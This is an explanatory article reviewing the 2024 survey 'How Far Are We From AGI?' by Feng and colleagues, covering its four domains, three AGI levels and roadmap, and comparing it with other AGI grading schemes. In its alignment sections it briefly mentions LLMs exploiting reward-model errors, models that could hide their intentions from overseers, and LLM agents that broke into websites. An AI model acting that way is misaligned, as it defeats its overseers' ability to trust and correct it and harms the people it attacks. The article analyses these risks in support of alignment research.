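# "How Far Are We From AGI?": the 2024 survey by Feng et al. and its three-level roadmap

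## What is the survey, and what does it say an AGI would need?

*How Far Are We from AGI* (2024), by Feng, Jin and colleagues, is a long survey of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can do. It reviews hundreds of existing papers instead of reporting new experiments. Many of those papers are about large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4, which learn by predicting text. The authors wanted to know how far these models were from AGI and what reaching it would take. They sort the requirements into four domains (Internal, Interface, System and Alignment), define three levels of AGI, and sketch a route between them.

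The authors are Tao Feng, Chuanyang Jin, Jingyu Liu, Kunlun Zhu, Haoqin Tu, Zirui Cheng, Guanyu Lin and Jiaxuan You. They posted the preprint on 16 May 2024. A revised version appeared that October in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a peer-reviewed journal, with the new subtitle "Are LLMs All We Need?"

### The Vienna workshop

A workshop with the same name took place in Vienna on 11 May 2024, five days before the preprint. It was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The event's website, ICLR AGI Workshop's *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), lists five organisers: Jiaxuan You, the survey's corresponding author; Ge Liu and Yunzhu Li, his colleagues at the University of Illinois; Song Han of MIT; and Dawn Song of Berkeley. The site's copyright line names Jiaxuan You and Tao Feng, the survey's first author.

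The day had keynotes from Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind, Yejin Choi of the University of Washington, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, Song Han and Yoshua Bengio, followed by a panel on the title question. The organisers promised in the ICLR AGI Workshop's *Workshop Schedule* (2024) to "compile a comprehensive summary to guide the broader AI and ML community". The survey is very likely that summary, as it contains a subsection on the workshop's talks, which the authors wrote up with the speakers' consent.

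The survey was developed alongside the ICLR workshop and reports on it, but does not seem to have been one of the workshop's own papers. ICLR's programme page, *How Far Are We From AGI*, lists the accepted papers by author, and the survey's team of eight is not among them. The one entry that Tao Feng leads has different coauthors. Judging by the publication list in ML Anthology's *Han, Pengrui*, that entry is *Thought-Retriever* (2024), by Feng, Han, Lin, Liu and You, which presents a method for letting an LLM draw on more outside text than fits in its input.

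### What counts as AGI

Feng and colleagues define AGI by its ability to carry out "diverse real-world tasks with efficiency and effectiveness comparable to human intelligence". The organisers of the ICLR AGI Workshop had used a more familiar definition in its *Overview*, describing AGI as machines that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

The workshop's definition requires more breadth than the survey's, since "any" is stricter than "diverse". But the survey's definition covers "real-world" tasks, which include cooking and driving as well as proofs and essays, and it also requires efficiency. A machine that could answer every question a person can, at a million dollars a question, would be an AGI by the workshop's wording but not by the survey's. The real-world and efficiency requirements help explain why a paper about intelligence has so many pages on robots and computer chips.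 The survey's definition doesn't specify which tasks count, how many of them, or which humans set the standard.

The guiding question, taken from the subtitle, is whether LLMs are enough. In their overview of the workshop, the organisers had called the gap between LLMs and AGI "still significant", citing possible limits to what scaling up can achieve, weak reasoning, a lack of common sense and hallucination (fluent statements that are false). The survey's answer lies mostly in how it divides up the problem. It treats an LLM as one component, with memory, links to the world, infrastructure and oversight all needing to be built around it.

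The survey is most explicit about what an AGI would need when it discusses planning. It says that language models alone do not reason and plan consistently, and cites a proposal by Hu and Shu (2023) to add a world model, which predicts the results of an action, and an agent model, which holds goals and beliefs. But in one of its examples, Reasoning via Planning, a single LLM plays both parts by repeatedly proposing an action and predicting the state it would produce. If that works well enough, an AGI may need new ways of using LLMs more than it needs alternatives to them.

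### Internal: perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition

The Internal domain covers mental abilities. For each ability, the authors review existing work and then describe what an AGI would have that current systems lacked. Here and in the next two domains, "current" systems are those of 2024, such as GPT-4, Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 2, so the gaps below may not apply to later models.

Perception means taking in images, sound and video as well as text. A typical vision-language model of the time had an encoder that turned a picture into numbers, a connector, and a language model that read the result. The gap the authors dwell on is that researchers could not say which of these parts, or which feature of the training, gave a model its abilities. They want tightly controlled training experiments that take the system apart piece by piece. (This is really a gap in what people knew about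 machine perception, but it does limit how fast anyone can improve it.)

Much of the survey's discussion of reasoning covers ways to get better answers from a model without retraining it. In Chain of Thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Tree of Thoughts adds a search in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, looks ahead, and backtracks from bad ones. With self-consistency, the user samples many chains and keeps the most common answer. Feng et al. criticize these methods for needing explicit guidance or careful framing from a person. They expected that future models might do the same work implicitly, with no special prompt.

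Feng and colleagues see a deeper problem with cause and effect. Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that LLMs are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without any underlying causal mechanism. A test set from the same year, by Jin and colleagues, also suggested that LLMs were far from reasoning reliably about causes. If Zečević and colleagues are right, LLMs should fail mostly in unfamiliar cases, where the training text has no statement to repeat. That is why Feng and colleagues connect causation to generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations.

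LLMs are built without lasting memory, so they keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Engineers can add memory as text, which the system looks up and pastes into the model's input, or they can train the new information into the model's parameters. Storing text takes little compute, but using it takes a lot because the model has to process it again at every query. Training takes more compute at first but avoids this repeated processing. Text is also something people can inspect. The survey's best example of text memory is Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues (2023), in which characters in a simulated town keep a diary in plain English and retrieve entries according to how relevant, recent and important they are.

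The authors thought a system that could write, check and discard its own knowledge was still missing, since most retrieval systems drew on material that people had already written. Because a false or harmful entry could contaminate whatever such a system did later, they proposed validating new entries before storage and checking for anomalies afterwards. The survey's figures here need some care, because it describes context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as "now exceeding 16K tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), while its own summary of Vinyals's talk credits Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to a million.

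Metacognition usually means thinking about one's own thinking, but Feng and colleagues broaden it to include self-awareness, consciousness, personality, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and self-evolution, their term for a system improving itself without human intervention. The clearest gap is in self-evolution. Most 2024 systems described as self-improving repeated a task, with feedback after each attempt, and only a few recent ones carried lessons over from one task to another.

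The rest of this part is the weakest in the Internal domain. Some of the evidence is that ChatGPT usually scores as "ENFJ" on a Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, which shows that its answers are consistent but is very little evidence that it has insight into itself. The authors suggest that a future AGI may reach genuine self-awareness, but they concede that nobody knows whether AI can have human-like consciousness, and they offer no test for it. Theory of mind appears both here and under reasoning, so the four abilities overlap more than the list suggests.

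### Interface: the digital world, the physical world, agents and people

An intelligence that cannot act on anything would fail the "real-world tasks" part of the definition. The Interface domain is about those connections.

In the digital world, LLMs had already learned to use tools. Toolformer learned to call outside programs, and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, wrote code for new skills and kept the code that worked in a growing library. Systems such as CREATOR also made new tools, but within frameworks that people had designed, and the authors think a true AGI would have to conceive and engineer tools independently.

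For the physical world, the survey reviews robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In SayCan, for example, a language model identifies actions that would make sense for a request, a second component estimates which of them the robot can perform where it stands, and the robot chooses what to do based on both. The survey found that such systems adapt far less well than humans to changing surroundings. This is partly because a robot that sends its data to a distant data centre and waits for a reply cannot react quickly. The survey therefore calls for faster computation on the robot itself, and also for cheaper robots.

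AI agents can be linked to each other in two ways. One model can teach another, usually with a strong model producing training data for a weak one, though researchers had begun to test whether weak models could usefully supervise stronger ones. Or several models can work side by side. Here Feng and colleagues noticed a practical obstacle, which was that agents for web browsing, phone apps and games took in different inputs and were allowed different actions, so skill in one setting did not transfer to another. They favoured a remedy that several groups were trying, which was to give every agent a picture of the screen, a keyboard and a mouse, as a person would have. Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this in the video game *Red Dead Redemption II*.

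People also needed more control over AI systems. Users without a background in AI could not easily tell what a system was able to do or why it had done something, and the authors expected more capable systems to make this worse. They repeat an old point from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, that people get no value from automation when the burden of using it outweighs the benefit. This part of the survey draws on a tradition of design research that aims to augment human intelligence rather than replace it, which fits oddly with the survey's Level 2, where AI does replace people.

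### System: the machinery underneath

Feng and colleagues treat computing infrastructure as a requirement for AGI on a par with reasoning, which few other discussions do. They argue that many abilities of large models appear only beyond a certain size, and that engineering makes that size practical. This argument has some merit, since their definition of AGI includes efficiency. Still, infrastructure is a means to AGI, whereas the other two domains describe abilities.

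The architectural gap concerns how much computation long inputs require. Most LLMs are transformers, which compare every token in the input with every other. An input of *n* tokens requires on the order of *n*² comparisons, so an input ten times as long requires a hundred times the computation. The survey covers designs that avoid this, including state space models, which keep a fixed-size summary of the input and update it with each token. Their computation grows only in proportion to *n*. One of them, Mamba, reached more than five times the throughput of a transformer.

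Training has a different bottleneck, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers can copy the model and divide the data, split each layer's weights across chips, put different layers on different chips, or cut up a long input. Large projects combine these methods, and the best combination depends on the chips and the network between them. Finding that combination was still hard in 2024, although automatic planners had begun to produce plans as good as those made by hand.

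Memory runs short again when people use the finished model. To avoid repeating work, the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and with long inputs these can take up more memory than the model itself. Handling many requests together makes better use of the hardware but can keep each user waiting longer, a trade-off the authors regard as unsolved.

Under cost, the most interesting problem is how to value a piece of training data. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, measures an item's average contribution when it is added to the possible collections of other items. A dataset of *n* items has 2ⁿ possible collections, counting the empty one, so calculating the value exactly is impractical for any real dataset, and researchers estimate it from samples.

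As an example of the demand for memory, the authors say that an unoptimised Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs eight A100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. That number looks high, because at the usual two bytes per parameter the weights fill 140 gigabytes, which two such chips could hold, leaving the rest for working memory. Large models do still need a lot of memory, and the authors expected AGI to need a new generation of hardware. They imagined it running in three settings: large data centres, networks of volunteers' machines that no single party controls, and small private models on personal devices.

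### Alignment: five concerns and three families of technique

A system with all of these capabilities could still do the wrong things. The fourth domain, alignment, is about making an AGI fit human aims and values. The authors begin their discussion of it with five ethical concerns.

The first concern is fairness. Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3's output, and LLMs worked less well in other languages than in English. Trustworthiness is about false statements, which can do harm when they concern, for example, the dose of a medicine. The survey cites a finding that larger models did worse than smaller ones on a test of false claims, so scale alone did not solve the problem. Transparency means that the people affected can understand what a model does and where it fails, which regulators need as much as users do. On security, the survey cites Fang and colleagues (2024), whose LLM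 agents broke into websites without human feedback. On privacy, it distinguishes risks that AI creates, such as inferring someone's personality from a photograph, from older risks that AI makes worse, such as using personal data for a purpose the person never agreed to.

The survey reviews three families of techniques. Most LLMs of the time relied on one of them, online human feedback, and mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the LLM is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the LLM can learn to exploit its errors. The training is also unstable.

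Offline human supervision avoids some of that by working from a fixed set of human judgments. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known of these methods, the developer adjusts the LLM directly, without a separate reward model, to make the answers people preferred more likely relative to the ones they rejected. The two families overlap somewhat, and the survey discusses DPO under both.

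Both families assume that people can judge the answers. Scalable oversight is for cases where they can't, because the task is too complex or the system is more capable than its supervisors. One approach is to break a hard task into steps that a person can check. In Constitutional AI, people write general principles, and the AI uses them to produce its own training examples. In debate, two models argue for and against an answer in front of a weaker judge.

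Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these methods rest on assumptions. Judging an answer has to be easier than producing it, which may not hold for long and complex texts. The task also has to split into parts that can be done in parallel. They give sorting as a counterexample, but it is a weak one because sorting parallelises rather well. The most serious assumption is that supervisors can see a model's intentions. Feng and colleagues accept that scalable oversight becomes hard if a model can hide them, and they offer no solution.

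### Rules that tighten from tools to agents to humans

Their own proposal builds on the Interface domain. How strictly developers should constrain an AGI depends, they argue, on what it is dealing with.

The lightest rules apply to tools and to the software interfaces that programs use to call one another. The authors imagine an AGI in charge of an automated factory. Alignment here mainly means competence. The AGI must operate the machines accurately, follow instructions and raise profits within the time it has. It must also use each tool for its intended purpose, commit no crimes with it, and do nothing destructive while keeping production running.

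When it works with other AI agents, an AGI should cooperate fairly, should not manipulate or sabotage them to get its own way, and must not rebel against the limits its developers set. It must also keep other agents' secrets. Agents that work together often share memories, which may contain private data, so the authors want graded access permissions. They do not extend their factory example to other agents, but under these rules an AGI buying parts through a supplier's agent could bargain with that agent, but could not trick it or pass its order history to a competitor.

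The strictest rules cover how an AGI deals with humans. It must act safely even in situations that its instructions did not foresee, so obedience is no longer enough. It must say that it is an AI, and must not deceive people or play on their emotions. Any self-improvement must stay under human supervision, and the authors cite a consensus statement in which leading AI researchers proposed "red lines" for AI development. They also want the AGI to communicate with people mainly through language and images, because they think physical actions are more likely to cause unintended harm. In the factory, the AGI would warn a worker on a screen instead of moving her out of the way with a robot arm.

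The order reflects whose interests are at stake. Tools are inanimate, so the priority is the value the AGI gets from them, with light regulation to keep order. Other agents may represent other developers, whose interests deserve respect. Humans come last and get the most protection because the authors take a human-centred view of AGI's purpose.

This ranks interactions by who or what the AGI deals with directly, but the harm often reaches others. A factory controller that deals only with machines can still kill a worker or poison a river. The website break-ins that the authors cite under security involved only tool use, which puts them under the lightest rules. The authors do partly address this by forbidding crime and destruction even at that stage. It would probably be better to set the rules according to everyone an action can affect. An AGI running a factory would then be under the human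 rules most of the time, and the tool rules would cover few cases.

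## How do the three levels and the roadmap work?

Feng and colleagues divide progress towards AGI into three levels, an idea inspired by Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. A turning point separates each level from the next.

A Level 1 system, or Embryonic AGI, matches or outperforms humans on specific benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It depends on large datasets prepared by humans and assists people in some areas without replacing them. The authors put the best AI of 2024 at this level, with GPT-4 as their example.

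Level 2, Superhuman AGI, begins when AI can fully replace humans in real-world tasks. Such a system would be more accurate, faster and more reliable than people, and would need no human intervention. The authors thought very few systems had reached this level, and only in narrow specialities such as the board game Go.

People still have to build a Level 2 system. A Level 3 system, or Ultimate AGI, would take over that job too. Given even a vague goal, it would self-evolve without human help. Feng et al. describe its abilities as far beyond human ones, and call it idealised and possibly unattainable.

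This definition is hard to reconcile with the survey's own rules on alignment, which require human supervision of any self-improvement. If supervisors have the power to step in, the system isn't evolving "without any human intervention", and without that power they can only watch. Perhaps the authors mean that a Level 3 system would not need human help but would still accept human correction. That would be a sensible position, but they don't say so.

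### A personal assistant at each level

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a personal assistant. At Level 1, people use separate assistants for coding, design and health. Users have to check each assistant's feedback carefully and often have to try more than once.

At Level 2, each assistant takes responsibility for a whole job. The coding assistant writes a program and its tests, and supervises its release. The writing assistant gets the user's work published and then runs the marketing and sales. At Level 3, a single assistant coordinates several Level 2 assistants. It works from very general instructions, anticipates the user's concerns and offers alternatives with their pros and cons.

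The example makes Level 2 fairly concrete, because the user can stop checking the work. It clarifies Level 3 much less. The Level 3 assistant manages other assistants well, but it doesn't improve itself, even though self-evolution is supposed to define Level 3. The survey's other examples also leave out self-evolution. Level 3 transport is a network that coordinates vehicles across a city or the whole globe, and Level 3 video games are virtual worlds that players can't tell from reality.

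### The 17 criteria

The published version also has a table of 17 criteria, grouped under the four domains and a General heading. The criteria accumulate, so Level 1 requires 3, Level 2 requires 10 and Level 3 requires all 17.

| Category | Required from Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Surpasses humans in specific domains | Surpasses humans in real-world scenarios | Self-evolves without human intervention |
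| Internal | (none) | Adapts to new situations with minimal human help; generalises knowledge across domains | Shows creativity and innovation; makes complex decisions |
| Interface | (none) | Collaborates seamlessly with humans and other AI; learns to create new tools autonomously | Improves continuously through self-learning; shows empathy, emotional and social intelligence |
| System | Serves users very stably, quickly and in large numbers | Uses data, power and computation efficiently | Supports automatic learning, adjustment, collaboration and deployment |
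| Alignment | Follows human instructions accurately | Follows a given user's preferences accurately | Aligns strongly with the values and goals of users and society |

Level 1 has no criteria in the Internal and Interface domains, and none of its other criteria require generality. A Level 1 system therefore need not be an AGI by the survey's own definition. A pocket calculator arguably qualifies, since it beats any human at arithmetic, responds instantly and does exactly what the user keys in, although the authors obviously didn't have calculators in mind.

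The higher levels also have some surprising omissions. The survey discusses perception, memory and robots at length, but none of them has its own criterion. They count only to the extent that a system needs them to surpass humans in real-world scenarios.

### Where the scheme contradicts itself

Go is the clearest problem. A program that only plays Go can't generalise knowledge across domains, which is a Level 2 criterion, and it fits the Level 1 criterion about specific domains. "How Far Are We From AGI?" does say that AI has reached Level 1 "in many domains", and grading each domain separately could rescue the example. But the criterion about generalising across domains would then make no sense, and the scale would no longer measure how close anything is to general intelligence.

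The text and the table also differ on which abilities belong to which level. In the text, Feng and colleagues write that Level 2 systems might show creativity and can make complex decisions, but in the table they reserve both for Level 3. The two versions can be partly reconciled on creativity, since "might" means a Level 2 system could be creative but doesn't have to be. The mismatch on complex decisions is harder to excuse, because an AI could not replace a hospital manager without making them. Conversely, seamless collaboration is at Level 3 in the text and Level 2 in the table.

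No level stands for ordinary human ability, which appears only as a dashed reference line on a chart comparing the levels. A system that did every job exactly as well as a competent person would meet the survey's definition of AGI, which asks for ability comparable to a human's. It would also be able to replace people, particularly if it were cheaper, and so would pass the turning point for Level 2. Yet it would fail the table's requirement to *surpass* humans in real-world scenarios. This makes the title question difficult to answer. If Level 1 counts as AGI, the distance was already zero in 2024, and if it doesn't, no level matches the survey's definition.

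I would not call any of these problems fatal, but the order of the alignment criteria is more worrying.

A Level 2 system has to follow a given user's preferences, but society's values become a criterion only at Level 3, by which time AI could already have replaced people in most jobs. The Level 2 writing assistant could flood millions of inboxes with advertisements for its user's novel and still meet every alignment criterion for its level. "How Far Are We From AGI?" does better in its roadmap, where it calls alignment with human values and "societal betterment" crucial on the way to Level 2, and the table should probably match the roadmap.

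Finally, none of the criteria has a threshold. Feng and colleagues don't specify how stable "super stable" is, or which humans a system has to surpass and by how much. They also don't say how to classify a system that meets only some of the criteria. If a level requires every criterion up to that point, an AI that could do all human work but used energy inefficiently would stay at Level 1. If a level allows some misses, someone has to decide how many and which ones.

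The authors reply that their definitions "might be high-level and abstract but serve as theoretical guidelines". This fairly answers the complaint about thresholds, because nobody in 2024 could have given good numbers for most of these criteria. It answers the contradictions less well, because even a rough guideline shouldn't put the same ability at two different levels. Abstract definitions also fall short of one of the authors' stated aims, to "quantify existing limitations".

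### Testing systems that are better than their judges

Placing a system on any such scale takes tests, and Feng and colleagues want these to be comprehensive, fair and efficient.

A comprehensive test covers many subjects, tasks and formats, and checks whether a model can handle similar tasks it hasn't seen before. The authors admit that these two aims generally conflict. A fair test doesn't favour one area of knowledge. Its questions change over time so that a model can't succeed just because its training data included them. Some of the questions stay hidden, but the procedure is open enough for others to repeat.

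An efficient test needs little human labour and gives a reliable result from few questions. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 92% on 50 questions therefore has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, and halving that takes four times as many questions. Saving human labour can also make results less reliable. According to the survey, expert judges are good but expensive, while AI judges are cheap but only as reliable as the model doing the judging.

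Most benchmarks at the time used fixed questions with automatic scoring. Feng et al. wanted more general tests alongside them and mention three. In the "modern Turing test", an AI agent starts with $100,000 and has to earn $1 million. In the coffee test, it has to enter an unfamiliar American apartment, find the coffee machine and the ingredients, and make coffee. In the robot college student test, it has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and graduate on time. These tests are much closer to Level 2's "real-world tasks" than exam questions are, but Feng et al. don't tie any of them to a level.

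The hardest problem is super-evaluation, Feng et al.'s term for judging a system that is better than its judges. A match can show that a Go program is better than the human champion, but it gives little indication of how much better. Programs can still be ranked by playing each other, because the rules of Go determine who won. Mathematics is harder because checking a proof of a previously unproved theorem may take more expertise than any available judge has.

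The preprint offered no remedy for this problem. The published version suggests Lean, a system that uses formal logic to check each step of a proof by computer. Nobody then has to follow the whole argument, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This works only where people can state success formally, which rules out most of the jobs that a Level 2 system is supposed to take over.

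Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval*, where they gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers that a program could check. They initially marked the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrong on several problems where it was right. They then went back to the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, the agent had solved 49 of the 50. The researchers caught these errors because the agent disagreed with the answer key, so a mistake that it shared with the experts could easily have gone unnoticed.

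A more systematic approach is to audit the test itself, as physicists did for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). For each disputed problem, a specialist first checked whether the question was well posed and the reference solution correct, then decided whether the model's answer or the grading was at fault. This takes a lot of expert time, which conflicts with the survey's call for tests that need little human labour. It also works only while experts can recognise a correct answer.

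### From one level to the next

For the step from Level 1 to Level 2, the authors mainly recommend larger models that can keep growing, and more and better training data. They expect this to improve generalisation, and they also call for strong safety protocols.

Elsewhere in the survey, Feng et al. are less confident about scale. They point out that each further improvement takes exponentially more resources, and that creative thought, real-world intuition and ethical reasoning may not come from scale alone. For instance, if a model's error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. A small fall in error can still bring a large gain in useful ability, so this doesn't show that scaling fails. But the survey offers little besides scaling for the first step, and Level 2 also requires things like tool-making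 and reliable work without supervision, which depend on more than model size.

For the step from Level 2 to Level 3, the survey calls for continuous learning, which means that a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills while in use, and for the ability to combine information from very different fields. Continuous learning makes oversight harder, because a system that inspectors approved in January may behave differently by June. The survey therefore calls for oversight and ethical rules that people keep updating as the AI changes.

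### Automated coding as a route to Level 3

Feng and colleagues also make two more specific proposals for reaching Level 3. One is an AI that plans and writes code by itself. They argue that systems at Levels 1 and 2 can't evolve on their own because they depend on people for data and goals, and that coding could remove both dependencies.

Code would supply training data because a program can act on the world and return a result. The AI would write a program, run it and train on the result. Several coding agents with different roles could produce more data by interacting.

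The same results are supposed to supply goals. The AI tries different approaches to a task and gets feedback on how well each one worked. Sometimes the feedback is differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change to its parameters would change the score, and adjust them directly. When it isn't, as with a test that a program either passes or fails, the system can use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to good results more likely in future. Feng et al. conclude that a stronger AGI could evolve without people specifying its goals.

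The argument about data is reasonable, at least for things a program can reach and measure quickly. The argument about goals has a gap, because feedback can only show how well an attempt went if there is already a standard of success. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but not whether it was worth writing. Even for code, Feng and colleagues concede that no single automatic measure captures quality, which includes speed, correctness and readability.

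Later evidence points to the same weakness. The coding route has advanced, and AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress it found in areas such as programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

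Setting goals is one of those tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Similarly, in physics, Chandra and colleagues thought that agents that solved nearly all the problems they were given were poor at switching to an easier question when stuck. When asked for new problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. This was the researchers' impression, not a measurement, and they don't claim it will last. For now, it suggests that AI can be much better at reaching goals than at choosing them.

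Feng et al. became more cautious between versions, though the mechanism they describe stayed the same. In the preprint, they wrote that with an "advanced code machine" Ultimate AGI would be "just around the corner". In the published version, they write only that coding AI could significantly accelerate progress.

### Realistic simulation as a route to Level 3

The other proposal is a "super realistic" simulation of the world, meant to address the problem that good results on benchmarks often don't carry over to real situations. A realistic simulator would generate large amounts of training data, which the authors expect to be less noisy and biased than data that people collect. It would also reproduce real-world causal laws and the interactions between agents, so that a strategy tuned in the simulator would work outside it. For example, a robot could learn from breaking thousands of simulated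 cups before it handled a real one.

The weak point is how the simulator gets built. Feng et al. suggest using generative models, which learn from data, and describe the output as "unbiased". But in their chapter on world models, they warn that such models inherit bias from their training data and that errors accumulate. A simulator that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. Not every error matters, and engineers can correct a simulator against real measurements, but then the approach depends on real-world data again. A simulator that captured the causal laws of the whole world, including how people behave, would be about as hard to build as the AGI it is meant to train.

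It's also unclear why simulation is a route to Level 3. The authors say that the mismatch between benchmarks and reality limits systems at Levels 1 and 2. Yet a Level 2 system, by definition, can already replace people in the real world, so simulation seems better suited to the step from Level 1 to Level 2. It could still help with self-evolution by giving a coding AI a cheap, safe place to experiment, though the AI would need a standard for judging the results.

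### The obstacles the authors concede

Feng and colleagues accept that both routes may fall short. Artificial neural networks, on which all LLMs depend, might be the wrong approach, and finding a better one could take advances in mathematics, physics, neuroscience and manufacturing. This is the closest they come in the roadmap to answering "no" to their subtitle, "Are LLMs All We Need?"

Society might also refuse to accept AGI. People worry about privacy, autonomy and jobs, and may not want an AGI to make decisions about human lives, even if its decisions would be good. Attitudes will differ between communities. This obstacle would arise well before Level 3, since an AI that could replace doctors or soldiers would still need society's permission to do so.

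Physics sets limits too. Chips overheat if engineers pack too many components onto a flat surface, and signals can't travel faster than light. Power and materials are also finite, and the authors expect that people will eventually have to ask whether a system is worth its cost. Human-level intelligence is possible within these limits, since the brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so they matter more for the claim that Level 3 would be far beyond human capacity.

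Finally, Feng et al. concede that because they were writing from what they considered the first stage, their understanding of the higher levels might be shaky or become outdated, and researchers might have to redefine Ultimate AGI along the way. They add that technical progress may turn out to be "local", in which case researchers would have to go back and start again from a different place.

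## How does it compare with other ways of grading progress towards AGI?

The survey's levels derive from a scheme devised at Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) asked how well an AI system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it can perform. A revised version, *Position* (2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

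Performance has five grades above "No AI". An Emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system beats everyone. A later revision renamed Virtuoso "Exceptional". Each grade has a narrow and a general form. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a Superhuman Narrow AI. A general system gets the grade it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could be Superhuman at some.

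Autonomy has its own scale of six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, AI as a consultant, AI as a collaborator, AI as an expert that leads the work, and AI as a fully autonomous agent. Better abilities make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive will need a car they can drive themselves.

### The six principles

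Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
- Consider both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
- Judge a system's potential, not whether anyone has deployed it.
- Use tasks that resemble things people value in real life ("ecological validity").
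- Describe the path to AGI, not just the endpoint.

Feng and colleagues cite these principles as the inspiration for their levels, but follow only some of them. The levels do best on ecological validity, since Level 2 is about real work rather than exam questions. They also describe a path, but it has no level between a system that beats people on benchmarks and one that can replace them, a wide range where Levels of AGI has most of its grades.

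One Level 2 criterion, that the system be "built with data, power and compute efficiency", breaks the principle about processes. Two systems with identical abilities could get different levels because one took more electricity to train. Level 3 breaks the principle less clearly. It depends on how a system improves, but improving oneself is also an ability, and Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the metacognitive tasks.

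The conflict over physical tasks matters more. Morris and colleagues could class a system as a Superhuman AGI if it did all the world's desk work better than anyone but couldn't control a robot. Under the survey's levels, the same system might stay at Level 1, because real-world tasks include physical ones.

The wording of Level 2 fits the principle of judging potential rather than deployment, because it requires the *ability* to replace people. The infrastructure criteria conflict with that principle. Even Level 1 requires fast, stable service to large numbers of users, so a laboratory prototype that could solve any problem overnight would fail it. Morris and colleagues also have trouble applying the principle. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as an Expert Narrow AI, but say that it may be only Competent in practice because most users struggle to write good prompts. They then ask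 for benchmarks that measure deployed performance, which fits poorly with judging potential.

### What one ladder loses, and what the survey adds

The survey departs furthest from the principle about generality and performance. It ranks systems on a single scale, while DeepMind's grid can show that one system is broader and another deeper. An AI that did most cognitive jobs as well as the median professional would be a Competent AGI on that grid. The survey has no level for ordinary human ability, so it would place the same AI at Level 1, along with a chess program.

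The roadmap's levels also combine capability with autonomy, since a Level 2 system works without human intervention. This makes it hard to tell whether AI has reached a higher level because it became more capable or because people stopped checking it. The difference matters for safety. Morris and colleagues associate full autonomy with misalignment and the concentration of power, and a developer can avoid some of that risk by using a very capable system only as a consultant.

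However, the survey covers infrastructure and alignment, which the grid leaves out. Infrastructure determines whether an ability is cheap and reliable enough to matter. Morris and colleagues discuss alignment as a risk and assume that a fully autonomous agent would be aligned, but their performance grades don't measure it, so a system that deceived everyone could still be graded Superhuman.

However, making alignment a condition of the higher levels could give an extremely dangerous system a low grade. Read strictly, the table would put a system with every other Level 3 ability at Level 2 if it ignored society's values, and at Level 1, alongside GPT-4, if it also ignored its user's preferences. It would be safer to report alignment separately from the level.

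### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale is the simplest of the alternatives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reports that the company showed it to employees at a meeting on 9 July 2024, and calls it a work in progress. Its five stages are Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. A Reasoner solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. An Agent can act for a user over several days, and AI at the last stage can do the work of a whole organisation.

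OpenAI's scale measures the kind of role an AI can fill. The company's executives assigned the grade, telling staff that OpenAI was at the first stage and close to the second. They had no published test or threshold to support this, so Fortune (2024) was fair to remark that the tiers might make progress *appear* systematic and driven by metrics.

The stages are also loosely worded. The OpenAI document quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) defines an Innovator as AI that can "aid in invention", while Bloomberg describes it as AI that comes up with innovations. AlphaFold arguably met the first, easier definition years earlier, though it couldn't hold a conversation. So a system can reach a late stage without passing through the earlier ones.

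OpenAI's stages, like the survey's levels, combine ability and autonomy in a single scale. The Organizations stage also resembles the survey's Level 3 personal assistant, which manages several other assistants. But OpenAI's stages don't cover self-improvement, cost or alignment, and they don't measure breadth.

### Testing AI as psychologists test people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures AI against the range and depth of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Two of its authors are connected to the survey through the Vienna workshop, which Dawn Song helped organise and where Yoshua Bengio spoke.

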